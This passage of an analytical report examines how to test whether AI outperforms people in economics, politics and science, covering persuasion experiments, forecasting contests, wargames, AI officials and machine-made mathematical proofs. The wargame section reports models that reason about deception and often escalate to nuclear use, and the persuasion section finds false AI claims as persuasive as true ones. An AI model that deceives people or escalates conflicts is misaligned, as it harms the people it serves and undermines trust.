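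When the comparison includes people who use AI, a machine can't pass the test just by outperforming workers with outdated tools. If employers pay more for a person with AI than for the same AI alone, human work still has economic value in that job.

Restrepo's argument shows how this trial could miss a change that had already happened. Employers might keep people in most jobs because computing power had become too valuable to use for that work. The trial's results would then favour humans even as their share of national income shrank towards zero. In that case, a better sign of the change would be a persistent fall in the labour share, together with evidence that machines were doing the essential work. Statisticians would have to rule out other causes of the fall, such as higher rents or monopoly profits.

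## Testing political superiority

What employers pay for a machine's work shows how much they think it is worth, but political power has no comparable price. Researchers have instead tested separate skills that politicians use: persuading people, forecasting events, planning against opponents and building coalitions. Holding office is different because other people grant it, and they could deny it to a machine that has all these skills or give a title to one that has none.

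### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

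The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. The debaters also chose the issues that everyone argued about. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
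| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after practising against the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

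This supports Wiener's point that machines can outdo people through speed alone. However, the experiment did not test AI against an organised group. It allowed only one persuader per conversation and disabled pasting, whereas several debaters sharing a conversation could write much more than one, and a campaign could prepare replies in advance. The experiment also had no one arguing the other side. In an election, the voter would also hear from an opponent, who might be using the same AI.

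The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also get people to act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The result is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, though giving away a few pence is at most a very mild case of acting against one's own interests.

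When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

The effect on a whole electorate also depends on how many people take part. If 5% of voters had one such conversation, average opinion would shift by about 0.6 points (0.05 × 12.9) at first and about 0.1 points after several months. These points measure agreement, not votes. Most voters would not spend 14 minutes messaging a stranger about policy without being paid. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the experiments did not test them.

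### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus tests this by giving the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI bots, whose makers compete for prizes. It hides the professionals' answers from the bots, combines each side's forecasts into a team forecast, and compares them once the outcomes are known. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

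| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from chance. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring result as a narrow win for the professionals, who beat the bots on 64% of questions but lost by larger margins than they won by. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten bots.

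The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from the institute's own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared machines that keep improving with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable. The objection does not apply to Metaculus, where machines and humans answer the same questions in the same season.

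In September 2026 an AI bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other bots second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The bot beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Advice this cheap may bring its supplier little power, which was the difficulty with Carlsmith's list of tasks. The cup is weaker evidence than the team contest of how bots compare with the best humans, because it is open to anyone and the best forecasters may not enter.

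AI had a clearer lead in the contest described in Smelser's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (2026). Language models compared 30 live crowdfunding projects in pairs and predicted which project in each pair would raise more money. The projects started after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the results. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the winner in nearly four out of five pairs. The best human result, among 346 managers and three investors with MBA training, was about three out of five.

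In a test on 30 crowdfunding campaigns, adding human judgement to the best model's forecasts made them less accurate. NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* calls this an "augmentation trap". It is a counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI should be compared with people who use AI, because here the model was more accurate without human input. But the sample is small and comes from one market, and raising money is not the same as building a successful company. Felipe Csaszar, one of the researchers, said the result was not a "chess moment" for strategy.

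All these contests use questions with clear answers that are known within months. A government also has to judge what a pension reform will do over 30 years, and few forecasters of any kind have a track record over periods that long. It must act on its forecasts as well. A prime minister who knows that a coalition partner has a 70% chance of leaving still has to decide what to offer them to stay.

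### Planning ahead

Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, had language models run a fictional battery company for eight simulated years. Each year the model set prices, forecast sales and divided a small research budget between an established battery, which at first brought in 80% of revenue, and a new one that might eventually replace it. The exercise is common in business schools, so the researchers changed the names in it to keep models from recalling published advice. They scored each run by giving equal weight to total profit, other revenue over the eight years, and final-year revenue from the new battery.

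Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the average of 249 MBA students on their first attempt, and OpenAI's o3-mini did best. Later and generally more capable models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below the students. These later models made good profits from the old battery but invested too little in the new one. GPT-5, for instance, paused research on the new battery because the benefits would take too long to arrive.

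Nobody told the models to value growth, so GPT-5 may have played well if its aim was profit. When Allen and McDonald told the models to focus on the new battery, GPT-5 improved only slightly, while o3-mini overinvested and did much worse. The comparison with students is rough because they spent an hour or two on an ungraded exercise. The study's most useful finding is that strategic skill did not rise steadily with scores on science questions. The newest models it tested date from 2025, so it cannot show whether later ones have the same weakness.

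Epoch AI's board-game test, reported in July in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. In Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness and tries to complete objectives over several in-game days. Damage, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck runs out.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
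|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The models gained only about a quarter of the extra rounds that an expert gains over random play. They also showed little sign of learning over repeated games, even though they could take notes.

That changed within three months. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the best models since GPT-6 Astra have scored above the median human on average and occasionally matched the top humans. Only 13 people finished the test, all recruited through its creators. GPT-6 Astra first did well by exploiting one powerful card, as the best human player had, and Epoch AI then banned the card. Opus 5.5 later completed five more of the 21 objectives when it had ten games to learn from instead of two.

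Neither test includes an opponent who is trying to outwit the player. The battery company's rivals follow a program, and Earthborne Rangers has no rivals. Players can also repeat the board game until they understand it, but a government gets only one attempt at each crisis.

### Wargames and Diplomacy

Wargames include opponents but seldom have a clear winner. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models control simulated countries and found that all five sometimes escalated conflicts in ways hard to predict. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set newer models against one another in simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned at length about deception and credibility, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game.

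Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than a hundred national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed, but differed in which actions they chose. The models' behaviour also barely changed when the researchers told them they were simulating pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A machine that replaced a cabinet might therefore leave out important disagreements among its members.

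These results show how models behave in a crisis, but not whether they handle one better than people do. Escalation could be a blunder or a successful bluff, and a simulation can't show which it would have been. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, is more concerned with speed. His informal trials, which he calls anecdotal evidence, suggested that AI strategists might exchange dozens of moves a day and drift towards conflict while human leaders struggled to keep up.

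Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and can break them at will, allows a direct comparison between machines and people. In 2022 Meta's system Cicero played 40 anonymous online games. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) later studied about two dozen games and concluded that Cicero owed its success more to its moves than to its negotiation. The human players were better than Cicero at persuading and deceiving.

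Cicero therefore shows that a machine can win a game about alliances without being especially good at making them. The alliances also last only a few hours and have no consequences outside the game. A party leader has to keep the same allies through an unpopular budget and the next election, and those allies remember who broke a promise.

Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI can help people agree. Groups of people in the UK discussed divisive questions, and an AI system wrote statements that each group might endorse. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Drafting compromises is part of political work, and machines seem to be good at it, although the AI's lead was small and members of a coalition must also agree on how to divide offices and money.

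### Machines in public office

Albania gave an AI system the most senior title so far. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, previously an assistant on the government's online services portal, as minister for public procurement. He said it would keep corruption out of public contracts. But the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

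Diella left the power to award contracts with people. Someone has to write the criteria, decide which documents it sees and sign the result, and the state agency that built it could change how it works. In December 2025 Albanian prosecutors placed the head of that agency under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Whatever the outcome of the case, replacing an official with a program moves the opportunity for corruption to whoever controls the program.

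The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that a national AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. An adviser can have great influence, but the ministers keep the right to ignore its advice.

Voters have also had a few chances to choose a machine. In 2024 the businessman Steve Endacott stood for the British parliament as the human representative of "AI Steve" and received 179 votes. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, that year, promised to let a chatbot make his decisions, and received about 3% of the vote. Both candidates were obscure and their technology was limited, so their defeats are weak evidence of how voters would treat a machine with a good record in government. Both campaigns needed a human name on the ballot because the law does not recognise an AI system as a person who can hold office.

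### Drafts and advice

Machines probably influence governments more by advising officials than by holding office. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it told his colleagues only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion.

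AI use in official writing is now common. Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that language models had written or substantially altered about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases by late 2024. In a British trial that ended in 2024, 20,000 civil servants who used Microsoft's Copilot reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. This was their own estimate, and a separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no clear evidence that such savings made staff more productive.

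A draft is influential if officials accept choices in it that they would not have made themselves. Fabricated references are one sign that nobody has checked the draft. In 2025 journalists found nonexistent sources in a US government report on children's health and in an education plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. These cases show carelessness in particular offices, but they can't be used to estimate how often officials follow AI advice on the decision itself.

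Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) studied that question in the Netherlands. They gave people, including 1,345 civil servants, the same recommendation, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Those who were told it came from an algorithm did not follow it more readily. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, so they may have been unusually wary. The experiment also predates chatbots that can answer an official's objections.

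A government could measure the influence of AI advice by varying it at random in low-risk cases where either decision would be acceptable:

influence = approval rate when AI recommends approval − approval rate when AI recommends refusal

If officials in an experiment approve 85% of the applications that AI recommends and 25% of those it advises against, its influence is 60 percentage points. Repeating the experiment with a human adviser would show whether 60 is unusual. Officials might still be in control even if the figure is high, because they might have checked the advice and found it reliable. To find out, the government could insert some bad recommendations and count how many the officials reject.

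### From winning arguments to governing

The persuasion experiments give a reason to doubt that persuasive skill brings power. The elite debaters moved opinion nearly twice as far as random laypeople, but such debaters do not generally run countries. Politicians also need money, a party, a reputation and luck. If differences in persuasive skill among humans explain only a small part of who governs, a machine's lead of four or five points over the best humans may not give it much power either.

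The comparison with debaters is limited, however, because a champion can hold only one conversation at a time, whereas an AI system can hold millions. An AI system could also advise one minister every day for years, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, and no experiment has measured the effect of advice over that long a period.

Governing also depends on loyalty, legitimacy and learning from delayed results, which the tests leave out. Loyal supporters stay with a leader even when it hurts them, but nobody has to risk a career in an online game or a paid survey. Officials carry out orders they disagree with because they think the leader has a legitimate right to give them, and a strong argument does not create that right. The results leaders learn from can arrive years later and have many causes, so they may never find out whether a policy worked.

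A machine might avoid some of these problems by working through a human leader, who would provide the loyalty and legitimacy. Suppose a prime minister follows an AI adviser on every important decision. The public sees her as the elected leader, soldiers obey her and judges accept her signature. She still governs if she could dismiss the adviser and run the country with her own staff. But if her party could not win an election and her ministries could not write a budget without the adviser, the machine would have much of the power of office, even though it never persuaded the public that it should.

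Who controls a persuasive machine may matter more than how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if every campaign depends on the same few AI systems, the companies that supply them could tilt elections by deciding which positions the systems will argue for. Political power would then pass to those companies' managers, so a very small number of people would still be in charge even though machines had become superior persuaders.

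### A fair test against a political organisation

The LessWrong definition of "strategically superhuman" agents compares them with the best human groups, but every human opponent in these experiments was far weaker. A successful political party has pollsters, lawyers, local organisers, decades of experience and now AI, so testing a machine against one debater doesn't show whether it could outperform a party.

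A closer test would pit an organisation led by AI against one led by experienced politicians, with equal budgets and the same software. People would have to do some of the AI side's work, such as knocking on doors, but would follow the AI's plans. A third organisation, led by politicians and AI together, would show whether human leadership still added anything. Voters and volunteers would know who was in charge, because a win by an AI that had to hide its identity would not show that people accept its leadership.

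Running this test in national elections would be reckless. It could instead be run in student unions, housing cooperatives and professional associations, which also elect leaders, form factions and argue about money, and whose members could agree to take part. Success there would not prove that a machine could run a country, but failure would be some evidence that it couldn't.

The test would need many elections because luck decides some of them. Researchers would need about 194 two-sided contests to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that AI-led campaigns win 60% of the time rather than 50%. Metaculus can score 99 forecasts in a single season, but an association that votes once a year would need almost two centuries to hold 194 contests, so researchers would have to recruit about 200 associations.

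The winners would then have to govern for a full term, keep their coalition together through at least one unpopular decision, and run for re-election. If AI-led groups won more often than groups that combined politicians with AI, and members who knew what they were voting for re-elected them, machines would have shown superior political skill at that scale. The members would still hold power over the machines as long as they could vote them out and run the association without them.

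## Testing scientific superiority

A discovery works whether or not people accept whoever made it, so science could give machines influence that nobody voted to give them. Science belongs in the criterion because people can turn new technology into wealth and force. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. BASF opened a full-scale plant in 1913 to make fertiliser, and Germany used the process to make explosives during the First World War. Bostrom's list of superpowers includes technology research for the same reason.

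Haber's discovery was of little use until BASF had spent four years and a lot of money on equipment that could withstand the pressure. A machine that made such a discovery today would also need a factory.

Scientists do several kinds of work, and a machine might be good at only some of them. They solve set problems, which somebody else has already posed, and they judge which new questions are worth years of effort. They also run research programmes, which requires both skills as well as decisions about money, staff, equipment and when to give up. The programme that detected gravitational waves in 2015, for example, had begun about four decades earlier. Machines have made most of their visible progress on set problems.

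### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and 652 of those in an online catalogue were still unsolved in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of AI models on 68 of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue, selected problems he considered both significant and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

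GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups.

| | Fixed-budget test | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems Astra solved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| Total computing cost | about $20,000 | over $220,000 |
| Cost per problem solved | about $10,000 | about $44,000 |

The benchmark cost in the table may include the other models' costs, so the first cost per problem is a rough guide. Successful attempts cost only $47 to $1,384 each, and failed attempts accounted for nearly all the spending. Astra's success seems to have depended more on the problem than on luck. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, while all 172 attempts at the unsolved problems failed.

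Requiring the proof in Lean makes the test harder. OpenAI's 18-page disproof of Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart took 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model might therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before it could write it in Lean.

The test results were soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks solutions from any source, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

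The world's mathematicians had not solved these problems before. Some of the problems may have had little attention, so solving one doesn't show that mathematicians couldn't have done it. Nobody has a good estimate of how many the same mathematicians would have solved in those two months without AI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts include claimed solutions to some of the best-known problems in several fields. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

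Dividing 372 by 4,000 does not give a success rate, because one family can contain several results and OpenAI chose what to publish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland would treat that claim as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

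OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Outside experts had checked very few of the rest, so three out of 722 is not an error rate. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant, and that only one of those seven had a Lean proof.

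In late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 216 main results still had no Lean proof. Sutherland expects that most of the manuscripts are correct or fixable but that some contain errors, possibly serious ones.

### What a computer check leaves open

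Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and that the accompanying paper gives the same argument.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean code did not match its paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

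Mathematicians can also disagree about what a correct proof has achieved. In October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in the mathematical sense. This is half of another Millennium problem. Five physicists checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem and accepted the result on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the model's 1,147-page written proof. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement explicitly excludes this weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties.

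Some proofs may be correct without anyone understanding them. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses the model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The proof has a Lean certificate, but no human appeared to have understood it when Aaronson wrote, the day after the release. Researchers who rely on results they can't follow may also need machines to extend them, which would give people less influence over the field's direction.

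On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a 1979 conjecture about which calculations computers can do efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checking programs, though no full review by human mathematicians was on record.

Even counting only results with a Lean proof, machines have now solved problems in more fields than any one mathematician could master. They are probably better than the best individual mathematician at proving theorems they are given. OpenAI had not yet released its model when these results appeared, so the company's managers decided who could use that ability.

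### Who chose the problems?

It's less clear how well machines choose problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in the October release were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. They suspected that the model had posed some of them itself. OpenAI did not reply to the magazine on this point.

According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars running its model on the Millennium problems, and did so only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. People therefore chose what the model worked on, and they chose based on the problems' fame and news of a rival.

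Fast machines could also make researchers less willing to share promising ideas or say which problems they are working on. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison quotes, warned that even a rumour about someone's research can now set off a massive AI effort to solve the problem first. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their result because of a rumoured AI proof.

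Researchers could test how well a machine chooses research problems by mixing its questions with questions from leading scientists and hiding who wrote each one. Other scientists would decide which questions to work on, and a panel would check ten years later which had led to useful results. The delay is unavoidable because a good question may look unimportant at first.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

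A reader can check a proof without knowing who found it, but to judge whether a machine made a discovery by itself, the reader needs to know what the machine had been told. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026), Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory and said that Claude had found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

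Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that about 950 agents searched a huge DNA database. They noticed a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, accompanied by repeated DNA sequences. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Other researchers had already identified the enzyme, but Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the wider system, including the repeats and an additional protein. The system's function is unknown.

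Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the system for four years and had identified the repeats and the protein more than a year earlier. They had not published this work. They had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre raises the possibility that Anthropic trained later models on this information. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication.

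Both accounts could be true. Mestre's group may have made the discovery first, and Claude may have later made it independently. Claude would then deserve no credit for being first, but the result would still be evidence of its ability. It would be much weaker evidence if Claude had learned what to look for from the group's drafts. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, because Anthropic did not publish its exact prompts and only the company can inspect all the training data.

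Repeating the search with a model from before the group began using Claude would not show whether the agents had copied their discoveries, since a model that old would probably be too weak to succeed. Future tests could avoid this problem if laboratories deposited unpublished findings with a neutral organisation and kept them out of all AI tools. Agents could then search the same raw data, and any result that matched a deposited finding would be a discovery they could not have copied.

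Similar disputes have arisen in mathematics. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that the model had only found existing papers that Bloom had missed. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI published in August 2026 used recent ideas without citing them properly.

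The enzyme claim also concerns only the first step of a laboratory discovery. Claude found a pattern in DNA data, but someone still has to run experiments to find out what the system does. Extra computing can't make those experiments go faster than the cells grow.

### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work closer to a whole research project. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors then judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

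The original authors were unusually well placed to notice a weak experiment or an unjustified conclusion. They might also have been biased towards their own approach, so independent reviewers should judge such results too. Two cases are also very few, since agents that produced acceptable research three times out of four would still fail twice in a row about 6% of the time.

The result fits Epoch AI's failure to automate its own staff's work. An agent can write working code and run hundreds of experiments without detecting that they don't answer the question. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean would catch many such mistakes, which may be one reason machines have advanced faster there.

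These trials used older models than the ones that produced the autumn's mathematical results, so the trials need repeating. The trials also relied on people to choose the questions.

### How much AI research does AI do?

AI research matters more than other fields for the threshold, because Good's intelligence explosion depends on it. Most of the evidence on how well AI systems do this research comes from the companies building them.

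Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. In September it published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. That estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic reported both figures itself and used its own models to rate the work for the index. If the models tend to overrate Claude's part in a project, the index will be too high.

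Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The index and this finding are compatible. Suppose machines do a fraction f of the work and do it s times as fast as people, while the rest takes as long as before. Research as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f/s]

With f at 26%, even infinitely fast machines would speed up research by a factor of only 1.35. Machines would have to do at least half the work to double the overall speed. The calculation treats shares of work as shares of time and ignores any help Claude gives with projects it doesn't lead, so the true speed-up could be larger.

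OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own tests. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities.

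Whether such progress speeds up depends on how quickly further improvements get harder. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research. If the next improvement of the same size needs one and a half times as much research, it will arrive in three-quarters of the time, and progress will accelerate. If it needs three times as much, it will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow even though the machines are better.

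Measuring how much work AI does can't distinguish these cases. Observers would need to compare the time between successive improvements of equal size, while allowing for any increase in staff and chips. Chips matter because testing ideas for better AI usually requires large experiments, and a thousand automated researchers might have to wait for the same computers. The distinction is important because self-improving AI accounted for nearly all the hundredfold economic leads in Sytsma's model.

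### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has produced the best-known independent measure of progress towards completing longer projects. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often a model completes the same tasks. The model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model would complete half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself works.

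METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve of roughly this form:

probability of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the horizon (the task length at which the model has a one-half probability of success), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model completes about 94% of one-hour tasks but 9% of 160-hour tasks.

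| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In the January table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though other organisations later estimated a doubling time nearer four months.

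The measure no longer works well for the best systems because METR has too few long tasks. METR says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set. To find the point at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If a set contained only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one extra success would raise the success rate on them by 20 percentage points and could greatly change the estimated horizon. METR also warned that its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

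Longer tasks would help, but timing ten people on a month-long task would take ten months of skilled work. Even a reliable one-month horizon would compare the model with one person doing an assigned task that METR can score, whereas much of science is deciding what the task should be.

### Better than the whole scientific community

The members of a scientific community check one another's work, build shared instruments, train successors and pursue rival ideas at the same time. A machine could prove theorems faster than any person and still contribute less to science than the whole community does.

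The community also increasingly includes AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of the rise may reflect greater honesty about using AI, but mathematicians who work without it may soon be too few to serve as a comparison. A useful test would then have to measure what people still add to what machines can do alone.

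A research funder could give equal budgets to several programmes run entirely by machines and several run by leading scientists using the same AI. The machines could hire technicians to carry out experiments but not to suggest ideas. Every programme would choose its own questions, and the test should include fields with slow experiments, such as cell biology. After ten years, independent laboratories would try to reproduce the main results, and panels would judge their importance without knowing which programmes produced them.

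If the machines' programmes did better in most fields, people would no longer be adding anything to scientific research at that scale. That would be strong evidence that machines were superior to organised groups, but not to the whole community, because every programme would have drawn on outside work. To test that, the funder would also have to compare the machines' results with those of everyone else in each field. A machine network would have surpassed the community if it produced more of the important discoveries in most fields without using the community's new ideas, and could find and correct its own errors.

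Panels may struggle to judge results they do not understand, as with the Unique Games proof. Practical results are easier to judge because people can test them even if nobody can follow the reasoning that led to them. Doctors can find out whether a vaccine prevents a disease, and engineers can measure whether a battery lasts longer.

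## Measuring dominance across a whole society

Whether machines dominate a society depends on what people have let them decide, which economic, political and scientific tests don't measure. These tests give a system the access, money and instructions it needs, then measure what it achieves with them. A machine could therefore pass all of them without running anything in the society. If one company built the best machine manager, another the best campaigner and a third the best scientist, the three systems would have different owners and instructions, and all of them might still be in laboratories.

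Machines could also come to decide important outcomes without passing any test of superiority. The British Post Office's Horizon software kept the accounts of thousands of branches from 1999, and its faults made money appear to be missing. Courts presumed that the computer was working properly, and more than 900 people who ran branches were convicted of crimes. Horizon was plainly not superior at bookkeeping. The Post Office's managers defended it, so they held much of the power. But if software no better than a competent clerk decided benefit claims, loans, job applications and police patrols, and the people who used to make these decisions had left for other work, machines would decide a great many outcomes even though human experts could do each task better.

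### Thresholds for single models

Institutions that set thresholds for AI mostly apply them to one model at a time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, computer security, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

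In computer security, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal.

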